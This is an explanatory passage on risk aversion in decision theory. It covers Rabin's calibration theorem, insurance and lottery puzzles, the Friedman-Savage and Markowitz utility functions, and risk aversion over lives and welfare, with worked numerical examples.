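Pooling independent risks works differently, because the extreme results remain possible however many risks we pool. Consider an agent that judges a lottery only by its best possible result. It does not object to pooling, which leaves the best result unchanged, but it likes any spread that adds a higher prize. To rule out such agents, He and colleagues add a stronger continuity condition, under which an extreme result stops mattering as its probability approaches zero. With this condition, an agent willing to pool must be weakly risk averse but need not be strongly risk averse.

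Strong risk aversion requires an agent to diversify over all exchangeable pairs, which are pairs of payoffs that could swap places without changing their joint probabilities. Two similar shares that depend on the same industry might be an example. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati had earlier linked strong risk aversion to diversification over all equally distributed pairs, under more restrictive assumptions.

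The kinked agent accepts perfect hedges, such as betting on both sides of one coin to guarantee $10. But it would rather stake everything on one toss for $0 or $20, which it values at $8, than put half on each of two independent tosses, which gives the lottery it values at $6. So a weakly risk-averse agent can reject Bernoulli's advice to split up risks.

### Do these notions mark the limits of expected utility?

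Any agent that is weakly but not strongly risk averse breaks the independence axiom. Baccelli asks how far differences between the notions of risk aversion can distinguish theories of choice. In expected utility theory, weak, monotone and strong risk aversion are equivalent. In Yaari's theory, where utility is linear, an agent can be risk averse in the monotone sense but not the strong sense, as the kinked agent is. In the full rank-dependent theory, an agent can also be risk averse in the weak sense but not the monotone sense.

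But the rank-weighting agent breaks the independence axiom without any such gap, and it is strongly risk averse. Allais's choices don't require a particular kind of risk aversion either. A strongly risk-averse agent with u(x) = √x and the convex risk function r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) makes them with the original prizes of $1 million and $5 million. Baccelli gives another agent with the same u that also makes them but isn't even weakly risk averse, because its r exceeds p at low probabilities. He leaves open which further condition, short of independence itself, would define expected utility when combined with the absence of gaps.

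He takes a more promising idea from Machina, the conditional certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that could replace a lottery inside a larger one without making the larger one better or worse. For example, the toss for $0 or $20 can stand on its own or form half of a larger lottery whose other half is another such toss.

| Agent | Value of the toss on its own | Value inside the larger lottery |
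|---|---|---|
| Square-root agent | $5 | $5 |
| Rank-weighting agent | $5 | $7.50 |
| Kinked agent | $8 | $15 |

Weak risk aversion requires the first value to be at most the expected $10. Strong risk aversion also requires the second value to be at most $10 in every larger lottery, so the kinked agent, whose second value is $15, is not strongly risk averse. The independence axiom requires the two values to be equal. The rank-weighting agent violates it because its two values differ, even though both are below $10.

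## Why do people turn down small favourable bets?

A bet with an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 gains 50 cents on average, yet most people turn it down. The square-root agent would accept the bet if it had more than about $55, but the rank-weighting agent would refuse it however rich it was. They differ because their risk premiums shrink at different rates as the stakes get smaller.

### First-order and second-order risk aversion

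*First order versus second order risk aversion* (Segal and Spivak, 1990) introduced two terms for how an agent's risk premium shrinks when every outcome of a gamble with an expected value of zero is multiplied by a small number t. An agent is second-order risk averse if the premium shrinks with t², so that cutting the stakes to a tenth cuts the premium to a hundredth. An agent is first-order risk averse if the premium shrinks only in proportion to t.

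An expected utility maximiser with a smooth utility function is second-order risk averse, because its premium is about ½ · A(w) · σ² and the variance σ² grows with the square of the stake. For an even chance of gaining or losing $100, the square-root agent's premium is about 13 cents at a wealth of $20,000, half of what it was at $10,000. The rank-weighting agent values the same gamble at 19,900 + ¼ × 200 = $19,950, so its premium is $50.

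| Even chance of gaining or losing | Square-root agent's premium | Rank-weighting agent's premium |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | about $0.001 | $5 |
| $100 | about $0.13 | $50 |
| $1,000 | about $12.50 | $500 |
| $10,000 | about $1,340 | $5,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The agents agree only about the last gamble, in which they could lose everything. Either agent needs a possible gain of at least $60,000 to risk its whole $20,000 on a coin toss. The rank-weighting agent needs $300 to risk $100, which is again three times the stake, but the square-root agent needs only $100.25.

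The rank-weighting agent gives three quarters of the weight to the worse result, whichever side of the coin produces it. Let s be the amount it bets on heads, negative if it bets on tails. It values its position at w − ½|s|, and the graph of this value has a sharp corner at s = 0, where the agent's wealth is certain. The square-root agent values its position at about w − s²/(4w), and the graph of that value is flat at s = 0. The risk in a small bet therefore barely lowers the value, and any advantage in the odds is enough to make the square-root agent accept. Eeckhoudt and Laeven's two measures of risk differ in the same way, since doubling the stake quadruples a bet's variance but only doubles its maxiance.

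In *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, Segal and Spivak (1996) show that an agent is first-order risk averse if and only if some of its local utility functions, in Machina's sense, are not smooth. When the rank-weighting agent has a sure $20,000, its local utility function rises steadily up to $20,000 and is flat above that. An expected utility maximiser can also be first-order risk averse at a wealth where u has a corner, but a concave function can't have corners everywhere.

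### Rabin's theorem

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that explaining the refusals by giving an expected utility maximiser a more sharply curved u has absurd consequences for larger bets. Paul Samuelson had made a related argument about repeated bets in 1963, and Hansson had noticed the same basic problem in 1988.

The derivation below follows the one in Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, with smaller amounts. Suppose an agent with a concave u turns down an even chance of −$10 or +$11 at every level of wealth w above $10. The gain then adds no more utility than the loss takes away:

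u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

Because marginal utility never rises, each of the 11 dollars gained adds at least u′(w + 11), and each of the 10 dollars lost takes away at most u′(w − 10). It follows that

11 · u′(w + 11) ≤ 10 · u′(w − 10).

These two levels of wealth are $21 apart. So whenever the agent becomes $21 richer, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was. Since the agent refuses the bet at every level of wealth, we can repeat the step k times:

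u′(w + 21k) ≤ (10/11)ᵏ · u′(w).

The value of an extra dollar falls exponentially as the agent gets richer. Once the agent has gained $2,100, another dollar is worth less than 1/13,000 of what it was worth before.

Now measure utility in units of what a dollar is worth to the agent at its present wealth. The first $21 of a gain adds at most 21 units, the next $21 at most 21 × 10/11, and so on. However large the gain, the total can't exceed

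21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 21 × 11 = 231 units.

For losses, the steps get larger. Losing the first $21 lowers utility by at least 21 units, losing the next $21 by at least 21 × 1.1, and the next by at least 21 × 1.21. Losing $168, which is eight steps, lowers utility by at least 240 units. The agent must therefore refuse any even-chance gamble in which it might lose $168, however much it might win.

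Comparing whole blocks of dollars lowers the $168 to Rabin's figure of $100. Let v be the utility of the last $10 the agent owns. The first $11 gained adds at most v, and each further $11 adds at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before it, so no gain can add more than 11v. Losing the first two blocks of $10 lowers utility by at least v each, losing the next two lowers it by at least 1.1v each, and so on. Losing ten blocks, or $100, therefore lowers utility by at least 12.2v, which is more than any gain can add.

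In Rabin's best-known case, expected utility theory implies that someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Yet hardly anyone would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1 billion.

### At every level of wealth?

The theorem assumes that a person would turn down the bet at many levels of wealth, but turning it down today shows only that they would do so at their current level. Cox and Sadiraj note that several economists, themselves included, dispute this assumption. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth refuses the bet of $100 against $110 only if it owns less than about $551.

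We can calculate how wide the range has to be before the consequences become strange. An agent with the exponential utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is its wealth and α ≈ 0.00091, is indifferent between taking and refusing the $100 bet at every level of wealth. Suppose instead that the agent has this utility function only up to a certain amount above its present wealth, and values every dollar beyond that point equally. The table shows how the win it requires to accept an even chance of losing $1,000 depends on that amount.

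| Exponential utility up to | Gain needed to risk $1,000 |
|---|---|
| $1,000 above present wealth | about $3,400 |
| $5,000 above present wealth | about $56,000 |
| $10,000 above present wealth | about $4.7 million |
| Every level of wealth | no gain is enough |

Refusing small bets has no odd implications if the agent refuses them only within a $1,000 range of wealth. But few people would expect to change their mind about a $100 bet because they had become $10,000 richer, and people who already are $10,000 richer tend to refuse such bets too. An experiment with 41 German students provides some direct evidence. They chose between a sure sum and a favourable gamble with outcomes slightly above and below it, with a slight chance of playing for real money at a casino. Most preferred the sure sum at each of six levels from €3,000 to €110,000.

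### Utility of income

Cox and Sadiraj's main reply is that Rabin's theorem refutes only one version of expected utility theory. The axioms don't specify whether a lottery's prizes are a person's total wealth after the bet or the income from the bet itself. If the prizes are income, an agent can refuse the $100 bet at every level of wealth because its wealth doesn't enter the calculation.

They give the example of an agent whose utility for an income of y dollars is y^0.9 if y is at least 1, and 0.9y + 0.1 otherwise. The function is concave. It is straight for losses but bends noticeably over the first hundred dollars of gains. The agent needs a possible gain of about $149 to accept an even chance of losing $100, so it refuses the bet if the gain is only $110. It needs a possible gain of about $3,411 to risk $1,680, which is cautious but not absurd.

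However, this agent's choices depend on how its options are described. If it receives $10,000 and is then offered the $100 bet, it refuses. If it can choose between a sure $10,000 and an even chance of $9,900 or $10,110, it takes the gamble, although the possible levels of final wealth are the same. Many economists would call this reference dependence, meaning that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and would say it departs from expected utility theory. Cox and Sadiraj also propose a utility function with wealth and income as separate arguments, so that attitudes to risk can change as people grow richer. They leave open whether someone could lead such an agent through a series of trades that costs it money.

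People may turn down small favourable bets because they judge each bet by itself. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Schechter (2006) combined Paraguayan farmers' choices between risky options with survey data on their income. The choices fit this explanation better than the idea that the farmers added each bet to everything else they had.

### Do other theories avoid the problem?

Cox and Sadiraj argue that if Rabin's reasoning is a problem for expected utility theory, a similar problem arises for its rivals. In prospect theory, people can value gains with a concave function and also distort probabilities. With Kahneman and Tversky's estimates, the worse result of an even-chance gamble between two gains gets a weight of 0.58. Suppose someone prefers a sure x dollars to an even chance of x − 75 or x + 110, for every x above 75. The distorted weights alone can't explain this,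 since 0.42 × 110 is more than 0.58 × 75. So the value function must also be concave, and by Rabin's reasoning it must flatten absurdly fast. This person would take $6,000 for sure over a gamble with even chances of $4,000 and any larger sum, however large. Whether people have such preferences is a question for experiments, and Cox and Sadiraj don't claim that they do.

The rank-weighting agent avoids this problem because its utility function is linear. At every level of wealth, it turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, but it accepts any even-chance gamble that might win more than three times what it might lose. The drawback is that it won't risk even one cent on a coin flip unless it could win at least three cents.

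Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, extend Rabin's argument to these theories by adding background risk, the uncertainty people already face about their income, health or home. They assume that someone who refuses a small bet when their wealth is certain would also refuse it when their wealth is uncertain.

This is a demanding assumption for the rank-weighting agent. Suppose its wealth is equally likely to be anything between $10,000 and $30,000. Its premium for an independent gamble of ±$100 then falls from $50 to about 50 cents, and it accepts a gamble of −$100/+$110. The agent values a prospect at the expected value of the worse of two independent draws. When the two draws of background wealth are far apart, the small gamble can't change which is worse, so its gains and losses average out. The gamble adds to the premium only when the draws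 are within $200 of each other, which is rare.

Critics therefore object that Safra and Segal's assumption already rules out an explanation by probability weighting. The objection is fair, but it does little to support that explanation. Almost everyone faces background risk and still turns down small bets. If people treat risk much as the rank-weighting agent does, they must be considering the bet in isolation from the rest of their lives.

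Background risk doesn't solve the problem for expected utility theory either. An agent with background risk evaluates an independent bet using a function that averages u over the possible levels of background wealth. If u is concave, this function is too, so Rabin's theorem still applies.

### Loss aversion in the laboratory

Rabin thought the explanation was loss aversion, a tendency to give losses from one's present position more weight than equal gains. If losing a dollar counts twice as much as gaining one, the −$10/+$11 bet feels like a loss of $20 against a gain of $11. This again produces first-order risk aversion, but the corner is in how the person values outcomes rather than how they weight chances.

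Economists in Rotterdam tested the competing explanations on 77 students. They first offered an even chance of losing €10 or winning €11, and 88% refused. They had also measured each student's probability weighting and found the chance of winning that would give the gain and the loss equal weight under rank-dependent theory. This chance averaged 63%. If probability weighting explained the refusals, most students should have accepted the bet at these adjusted chances, but 74% still refused.

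Prospect theory requires a different correction, because people may weight the chances of gains and losses differently. When the experimenters measured these weights separately, they were equal at an average chance of 52%, close to the original even chance. With the correction made for each student individually, 87% refused the bet, almost the same share as at the start. Utility was linear for such small amounts, and students counted losses about twice as heavily as gains.

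A final comparison changed only how the choice was described. In one version, the students received some money and then chose whether to risk losing €10 for a chance to win €11, and 78% declined. In the other, they chose between a sure €10 and a gamble for €21 or nothing. The final amounts were the same, but no option looked like a loss, and 62% took the sure amount. Any theory in which only final wealth matters predicts the same choices in both versions.

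The experimenters attribute the refusals entirely to loss aversion, and find no role for probability weighting or curved utility. Their evidence against curved utility is strong, but loss aversion doesn't seem to be the only cause, since well over half of the students still chose the safe option when there was nothing to lose. Some of them may have treated the sure €10 as already theirs, so that getting nothing would feel like a loss, but others may simply have preferred certainty.

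### Insurance deductibles

People also pay to avoid modest risks outside the laboratory. When they choose a lower deductible, for example, they buy extra insurance against a small loss. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, examined customers' choices of deductible for home insurance. Most chose a low deductible, even though the extra premium was much more than it saved them on claims on average. To fit these choices with a standard expected utility model, Sydnor needed coefficients of relative risk aversion in the hundreds, compared with ½ for the square-root agent and 1 for Bernoulli's logarithm.

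An example shows why the coefficients get so large. A household has a 5% chance of making one claim in a year, so lowering its deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves it $25 on average. The square-root agent with $20,000 would pay less than $25.50 for the lower deductible. The rank-weighting agent gives the claim a weight of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so it would pay $48.75. For an agent with exponential utility to pay as much, α would have to be about 0.00095. At a wealth of $200,000, that is a relative risk aversion of 190, and such an agent would refuse any even-chance gamble in which it might lose $730, however much it might win.

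We can't tell from a single choice like this whether the household has a sharply curved u or gives too much weight to the claim, but we can if we add a third deductible. If the household overweights the claim and its utility is linear, lowering the deductible from $500 to $250 is worth exactly half as much as the first reduction, or about $24.38. The exponential agent would pay only about $17.51, because the first reduction already covers the dollars whose loss would lower its utility most.

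Another group of economists used this difference to estimate both attitudes from households' choices among several deductibles. They found that an important reason for these choices was that households substantially overweighted the probability of a claim. Loss aversion alone couldn't account for the distortions they estimated, even in a version of the theory where people compare each outcome with what they had expected.

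This result is compatible with the Rotterdam experiment. In the simplest form of loss aversion, the insurance premium and the deductible are both losses, so doubling the weight on losses doubles both sides of the comparison and leaves the choice unchanged. A coin toss, by contrast, involves both a possible gain and a possible loss. The probabilities differ too, and people may give far too much weight to a 5% chance while weighting an even chance almost correctly.

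Overweighting a claim may reflect a mistaken belief about its probability rather than an attitude to risk. A household that wrongly believes it has a 9.75% chance of a claim would also pay $48.75 for the lower deductible, even if it were neutral towards risk and valued every dollar equally.

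## Why do some people buy both insurance and lottery tickets?

A household might pay $48.75 to remove a risk by buying insurance that pays out $25 on average, and also pay $2 to take on a risk by buying a lottery ticket that returns $1 on average. An expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function would buy only the insurance, and one with a convex function would buy only the ticket.

This puzzle once helped to turn economists against Bernoulli's theory. Alfred Marshall believed in diminishing marginal utility, which implies that nobody who maximises utility will play even a fair game of chance. Since people do play, he concluded that they don't maximise utility when they take risks. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage replied in 1948 that Marshall could have dropped diminishing marginal utility instead, because he didn't need it to explain choices without risk (quoted in Starmer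 2004, *Friedman's Risky Methodology*).

### Friedman and Savage's curve

Friedman and Savage proposed a utility function that is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. Their reason, as quoted in Pryor's *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective* (1976), is that extra income has diminishing marginal utility when it improves a family's position within its social class, but increasing marginal utility when it lifts the family into a higher class. The two concave stretches represent the two classes, and the convex stretch represents the move between them.

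Here is one such function, with wealth x in thousands of dollars:

- u(x) = 3x − x²/50 up to $50,000
- u(x) = 100 + (x − 50) + (x − 50)²/100 from $50,000 to $150,000
- u(x) = 750 − 67,500/x above $150,000

The value of another $1,000 falls from 3 units to 1 over the first stretch, rises back to 3 over the second, and then falls towards zero.

Suppose a household has $50,000, which gives it a utility of 100. There is a 1% chance that a fire will cost it $40,000 and leave it with a utility of 28. Its expected utility is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 28 = 99.28, the same as the utility of having $49,290 for certain. The household will therefore pay up to $710 for insurance that pays out $400 on average.

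Suppose the household can also buy a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning $100,000. The prize would raise its utility from 100 to 300, so the ticket adds 200/20,000 = 0.01 units on average. Near $50,000, a unit of utility is worth about $1,000, so the household would pay up to about $10 for a ticket that returns $5 on average.

Friedman and Savage used the upper concave stretch to explain why lotteries usually have several prizes. A 1 in 200,000 chance of $1 million also returns $5 on average, but the household would pay only $2.93 for it. An organiser can therefore charge more for tickets by offering ten prizes of $100,000 instead of one of $1 million.

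Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They replied that people only need to behave as if they did, and that the theory should be judged by its predictions. This fits their view that the utility function u merely summarises choices between lotteries. Their explanation based on social class goes further, because it attributes the bends in the curve to what money is worth to people and leaves no role for a separate attitude to risk.

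Pryor tested this explanation on 60 precapitalist societies. If people gamble to move up in the world, gambling should be more common in unequal societies and less common among nomadic herders, who may starve if their herds fall below a minimum size. Both predictions held in his regression. He scored gambling from 0 (not reported) to 2 (economically important), and the most unequal societies scored about 0.95 higher than the most equal ones, other things being equal. But being in North America made a bigger difference, of 1.33 points, which suggests that custom matters a great deal. Inequality might also encourage gambling for reasons unrelated to a convex utility function.

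### Markowitz's objections

In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz pointed out what the curve implies for people at other levels of wealth. The table shows what three households with the utility function above would choose.

| Wealth | Most it would pay to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40,000 | Most it would pay for a 1 in 20,000 chance of $100,000 | Accepts a fair coin toss for $50,000? |
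|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $710 | $10.00 | No |
| $100,000 | $321 | $5.94 | Yes |
| $1 million | $416 | $4.55 | No |

The household in the middle of the convex stretch would stake half its wealth on a coin toss and refuse insurance at the fair price of $400. Few people with middling wealth behave like this. The millionaire household would never buy a lottery ticket, even at a fair price, although some rich people do gamble. Households that have only just become rich would pay less than the fair price to insure against falling back. For example, a household with $160,000 would pay only about $820 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $100,000, which is an average loss of $1,000.

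Markowitz's solution, as a University of Oxford talk abstract explains, was a utility function that depends on how far someone's wealth departs from its customary level and has an upper and a lower limit. Tshuva, in *A Model of Indivisible Consumption Categories*, describes the function as convex for small gains and concave for larger ones, and concave for small losses and convex for larger ones. Markowitz also assumed that a loss matters more than an equal gain, so that people turn down fair coin tosses. Because the curve moves with customary wealth, rich and poor people alike can insure against moderate losses and also buy lottery tickets.

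Markowitz's solution makes it harder to interpret the utility curve as the value of wealth. Suppose a household's customary wealth rises from $50,000 to $60,000. Before the rise, the dollars between these amounts would be a small gain, and, counting up from $50,000, each is worth more than the one before. After the rise, giving them up would be a small loss, and each is worth less than the one before, though the dollars still buy the same things. Markowitz still places the attitude to risk in the utility of outcomes, but he treats outcomes as gains and losses, as Rabin does when explaining why people refuse small bets.

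### Saving up for a car

Friedman and Savage's convex stretch might come from indivisible goods rather than social class. In 1965, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that people gamble because some goods can't be bought in small pieces. *Do consumers gamble to convexify?* (Crossley, Low and Smith, 2016) develops this idea with a model in which a consumer first decides whether to buy a lottery ticket and then whether to buy an indivisible good.

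For example, suppose a consumer's utility is the square root of their everyday spending, in thousands of dollars, plus 1 if they have a car, which costs $9,000. With $25,000, they are indifferent about buying the car, since √25 = √16 + 1. Another $1,000 adds about 0.1 to their utility just below this threshold but about 0.125 just above it, because someone who has paid for a car has less left for everything else.

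At the threshold, the consumer would both insure and gamble. They would pay $309 to insure against a 10% chance of losing $3,000, and they would also take a fair coin toss for $3,000. Well away from the threshold, they would refuse the toss. Even at the threshold, they would refuse any ticket that returns less than 80% of its price on average, which rules out many real lotteries. They would buy those tickets only if the good took up more of their money or mattered more to them.

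Tshuva extends the model to many categories of spending, such as housing and motoring, each with a minimum cost. Consumers reach a new threshold each time they can afford another category, so people at many levels of wealth may want to gamble. Gambling stops being attractive once they can afford every category.

The option to save or borrow weakens this explanation. Martin Bailey and two co-authors argued in 1980 that someone who wants a car should save or borrow for it instead of gambling. Hartley and Farrell (2002), in *Can Expected Utility Theory Explain Gambling?*, showed that a utility function with a convex stretch can still lead to gambling when people can borrow and save freely. But in their working paper, they add that this doesn't explain why anyone would gamble repeatedly. To explain that, they need to assume a market imperfection, such as a borrowing rate above the consumer's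 rate of time preference and a lending rate below it.

Crossley and colleagues used British survey data to test the idea that people play the lottery to afford a large purchase. If they do, winners should be closer to making such a purchase than people who inherit money, who don't choose when they receive it. Among households that probably couldn't borrow easily, a lottery win raised spending on durable goods five times as much as another windfall of the same size. Among other households, the source of the money made no difference.

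To test whether people simply feel freer to spend winnings than a relative's savings, Crossley and colleagues looked at people who had won only small sums, and so must have played. When credit-constrained players received money from other sources, they too spent more of it on durables than people who didn't play. This is good evidence that some people gamble to buy things they can't otherwise afford, and that motive requires no separate attitude to risk. Crossley and colleagues think it may help to explain infrequent lottery purchases, which make up nearly 40% of the total, but they don't claim it is the main reason for gambling.

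### Playing for fun

Many regular players may enjoy the game, and the enjoyment doesn't have to be large. If the square-root agent owns $50,000, a 1 in 200,000 chance of $100,000 is worth about 37 cents to it. It would pay $1 for the ticket if playing gave it pleasure worth another 63 cents. It could still insure its house, because leaving the house uninsured gives it no such pleasure.

This pleasure is separate from both the utility of the prizes and a person's attitude to how outcomes are spread over chances. Someone who plays for fun might have no interest in an equally risky investment, and should prefer a ticket every week to a single large bet once a year. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this pleasure the "specific utility of gambling". Their axioms can include it only if we count enjoyment of the game as part of the outcome, as Broome does with disappointment.

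Enjoyment explains repeated lottery play more easily than the desire to make a large, indivisible purchase does. But enjoyment alone doesn't explain why credit-constrained players would be closer than other people to buying durable goods, or why people pay so much for insurance.

Tshuva cites studies from several countries finding that poorer people spend a larger share of their income on gambling than richer people do. This reveals little about their motives, because the poor would also spend a larger share if everyone bought one ticket a week for fun. Some of the studies find that the poor spend more in absolute terms, which fits the theory of indivisible purchases better.

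### Overweighting the best and the worst

A risk function can explain both purchases without any curvature in u. The rank-weighting agent won't do, because its r(p) = p² gives too little weight to every improvement. It would pay $796 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40,000, but only a fortieth of a cent for a 1 in 20,000 chance of $100,000. To buy both, an agent must give extra weight to small chances of the best outcome as well as the worst. One function that does this is

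r(p) = ½ + 4(p − ½)³.

The weighting function rises steeply near 0 and near 1 and is almost flat in between. A 1% chance gets a weight of about 2.9%, whether it is a chance of the best outcome or of the worst. With linear utility, the agent's attitude to risk is entirely separate from the value of money. The agent would pay $1,176 for the insurance and about $15 for the ticket at any level of wealth, so Markowitz's objections don't apply.

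Kahneman and Tversky found a similar pattern in their experiments. People tended to take risks when the chance of a gain was small but not when it was large. With losses, they tended to avoid risk when the chance was small and gamble when a loss was likely. The study of insurance deductibles also supports the idea, since households gave far too much weight to the chance of a claim.

Yet the sizes of the prizes also matter. Tshuva cites experiments by Marc Scholten and Daniel Read in which people's attitude to risk changed with the amounts at stake, even when the probabilities stayed the same. An agent with linear utility would make the same choice if every prize were multiplied by ten. The weights also don't explain why most people refuse an even-money bet on a fair coin, since r(½) = ½ leaves the agent indifferent to it. A complete account would also need loss aversion or a curved u.

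### Liking risk while valuing money less and less

Alaoui and Penta use their coefficient of pure risk attitude, α, to explain why some billionaires buy insurance (positive α) and others gamble (negative α). Since these are different people, the example doesn't explain why one person does both.

But the theory allows for such a person. Consider again the agent with f(m) = √m and α = −0.1. From the formula for α_u, its risk aversion at wealth m is

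1/(2m) − 0.1/(2√m).

The agent's net risk aversion is positive below $100 and negative above it. Below $100, the value of an extra dollar falls fast enough to outweigh the agent's liking for risk, but above $100 the liking for risk is stronger. An agent with exactly $100 will pay $6.32 to insure against a 5% chance of losing everything, although the fair price is $5, and will also buy lottery tickets priced above their fair price.

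The agent will buy lottery tickets at ridiculous prices, such as $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of $10,000, which is worth one cent on average. This happens because √m has no upper limit. If f levelled off, u couldn't stay convex forever, and the agent could have a curve like Friedman and Savage's. Markowitz's objections would then apply to this agent too, because its choices would still depend only on its total wealth.

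We can't distinguish this agent from a social climber with the same u by looking only at their insurance and lottery purchases. For the social climber, moving up a class really is worth more per dollar, and α is zero. A choice involving a second good could distinguish them, such as the choice between hedged and unhedged gambles on money and the yardstick.

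## Can one be averse to risk in lives, welfare or anything else that counts equally unit by unit?

A rescue service can save 100 people for certain, or attempt a manoeuvre that is equally likely to save 300 people or nobody. If the prizes were dollars, someone might choose the sure 100 because the next 200 would buy less important things. But any of the people saved could be counted last, and each has as much to lose as the others. If every life saved counts the same, diminishing value can't explain why anyone would turn down the manoeuvre, which saves 150 people on average.

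The rank-weighting agent turns it down. If it values lives as it values dollars, it finds the gamble as good as saving (½)² × 300 = 75 people for certain, which is fewer than 100. For an expected utility maximiser with u(0) = 0, choosing the sure option requires

u(100) > ½u(300).

No straight line satisfies this, so u has to flatten as the number of lives grows. If u is the square root of the number saved, for example, the sure option has a utility of 10 and the gamble about 8.66. The gamble's certainty equivalent is again 75 lives.

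Bernoulli would read this concave u as showing that each additional life saved matters less. The first life saved would then add 1 unit of utility and the hundredth about 0.05, so saving someone when nobody else survives would be about twenty times as important as saving someone when 99 others do. David Friedman, who treats risk aversion as a taste concerning the good itself, has no other way to explain the choice. Alternatively, u might not measure the value of lives at all. In Dyer and Sarin's notation, f would be a straight line and g would be concave. The rescuer would then value every life equally but dislike the risk, the opposite of Hansson's gambler.

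### Does utility measure goodness?

John Broome called the view that utility measures goodness "Bernoulli's hypothesis". On this view, the better of two lotteries is always the one with more expected good, so a ranking of lotteries by how good they are can't be averse to risk in goodness.

The main dispute about it concerns a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem in terms of one ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall, and a further ranking for each person by how good they are for that person. Harsanyi assumes that all these rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He also assumes that a lottery is at least as good overall if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. This second assumption is called the ex ante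 Pareto principle. It follows that the overall ranking maximises the expected value of

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

where each uᵢ is a utility function for one person, with a suitably chosen unit.

Suppose the people in danger care only about their own survival. Each person's utility then has only two values, say 1 for living and 0 for dying, so it can't be curved. If everyone counts equally, the sum of their utilities is the number of survivors, so Harsanyi's assumptions require the rescue service to take the gamble.

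The Pareto principle is enough to show this if the service would choose the 100 at random from the 300. Each person then has a one in three chance of surviving under the sure option and a one in two chance under the gamble. Everyone in danger would want the service to gamble, however cautious they are, because any increasing risk function gives more weight to a larger chance of living. A service that takes the sure option therefore isn't being cautious on anyone's behalf. This seems a serious problem for aversion to risk in lives, and it doesn't depend on the independence axiom or on what would happen over many rescues. The case is less clear if the sure option would save particular people, such as those nearest the boat, since they would want the service to choose it.

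Welfare has more than two levels, so here the curve matters. Imagine two people whose utility is the square root of their welfare. If both have a welfare of 50, their utilities add up to about 14.1. If one has 0 and the other 120, they add up to only about 11.0, although total welfare is higher. Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal distribution, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare prefers the unequal one. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown only that overall good is a sum of utilities. Without Bernoulli's hypothesis, that result fits prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off, as well as it fits utilitarianism.

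Sen accepted that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them in every discussion of welfare. Harsanyi replied that representing people's interests by these utilities while refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers attempts to rescue Harsanyi's interpretation with the formal theory of measurement. He grants that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think their proposal succeeds.

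Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "welfare" had a precise enough meaning for him to get it wrong. She compares it to the size of cubic packages. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Similarly, people may agree which of two lives is better even if there is no fact about how much better it is. Harsanyi could then choose a scale on which utility measures welfare without contradicting what earlier utilitarians meant. Broome also doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of amounts of good.

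Aumann raises a similar difficulty about temperature. Someone might prefer an office at 40°F for certain to one equally likely to be at 30°F or 60°F. The second office's expected temperature is 45°F, but it would be odd to call this person risk averse, since nothing about their preferences makes Fahrenheit the right scale.

Risk aversion in welfare therefore requires a scale of welfare that doesn't come from choices between lotteries. Greaves considers three candidates. If welfare is happiness, we might count the distinct levels of happiness between two states, or measure whatever quantity in the brain determines happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. Or we might add up separate values for different parts of a life, much as Aumann does for goods, although she doubts that health, housing and education contribute independently. If any of these scales works, someone who prefers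 a welfare of 50 for certain to an even chance of 0 or 110 is averse to risk in welfare. Without such a scale, we can't tell whether they dislike the risk or whether going from 50 to 110 benefits them less than going from 0 to 50. This problem doesn't arise for lives, because we can count them without knowing anyone's attitude to risk.

### The disease problem

The best-known evidence about choices between lives comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked participants to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between the first two programmes in the table, and another between the last two.

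| Programme | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| ⅓ chance that 600 people will be saved, ⅔ chance that nobody will be | 28% |
| 400 people will die | 22% |
| ⅓ chance that nobody will die, ⅔ chance that 600 people will die | 78% |

The 72% of the first group who chose the sure programme look averse to risk in lives, since the gamble also saves 200 people on average. But when the descriptions mentioned deaths instead of survivors, most people preferred the gamble, even though the sure programme and the gamble each had the same results as before.

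The rank-weighting agent would choose the sure programme in both versions. It values the gamble the same as saving (⅓)² × 600, or about 67 people, and describing the other 533 as deaths doesn't change that valuation. An expected utility maximiser who cares only about the number of survivors would also choose the same programme in both versions.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with a value function that is concave for gains and convex for losses. Suppose people value a number of lives saved at its square root, and a number of deaths at minus its square root. The sure programme then scores higher in the first version (14.1 against 8.2), and the gamble scores higher in the second (−16.3 against −20).

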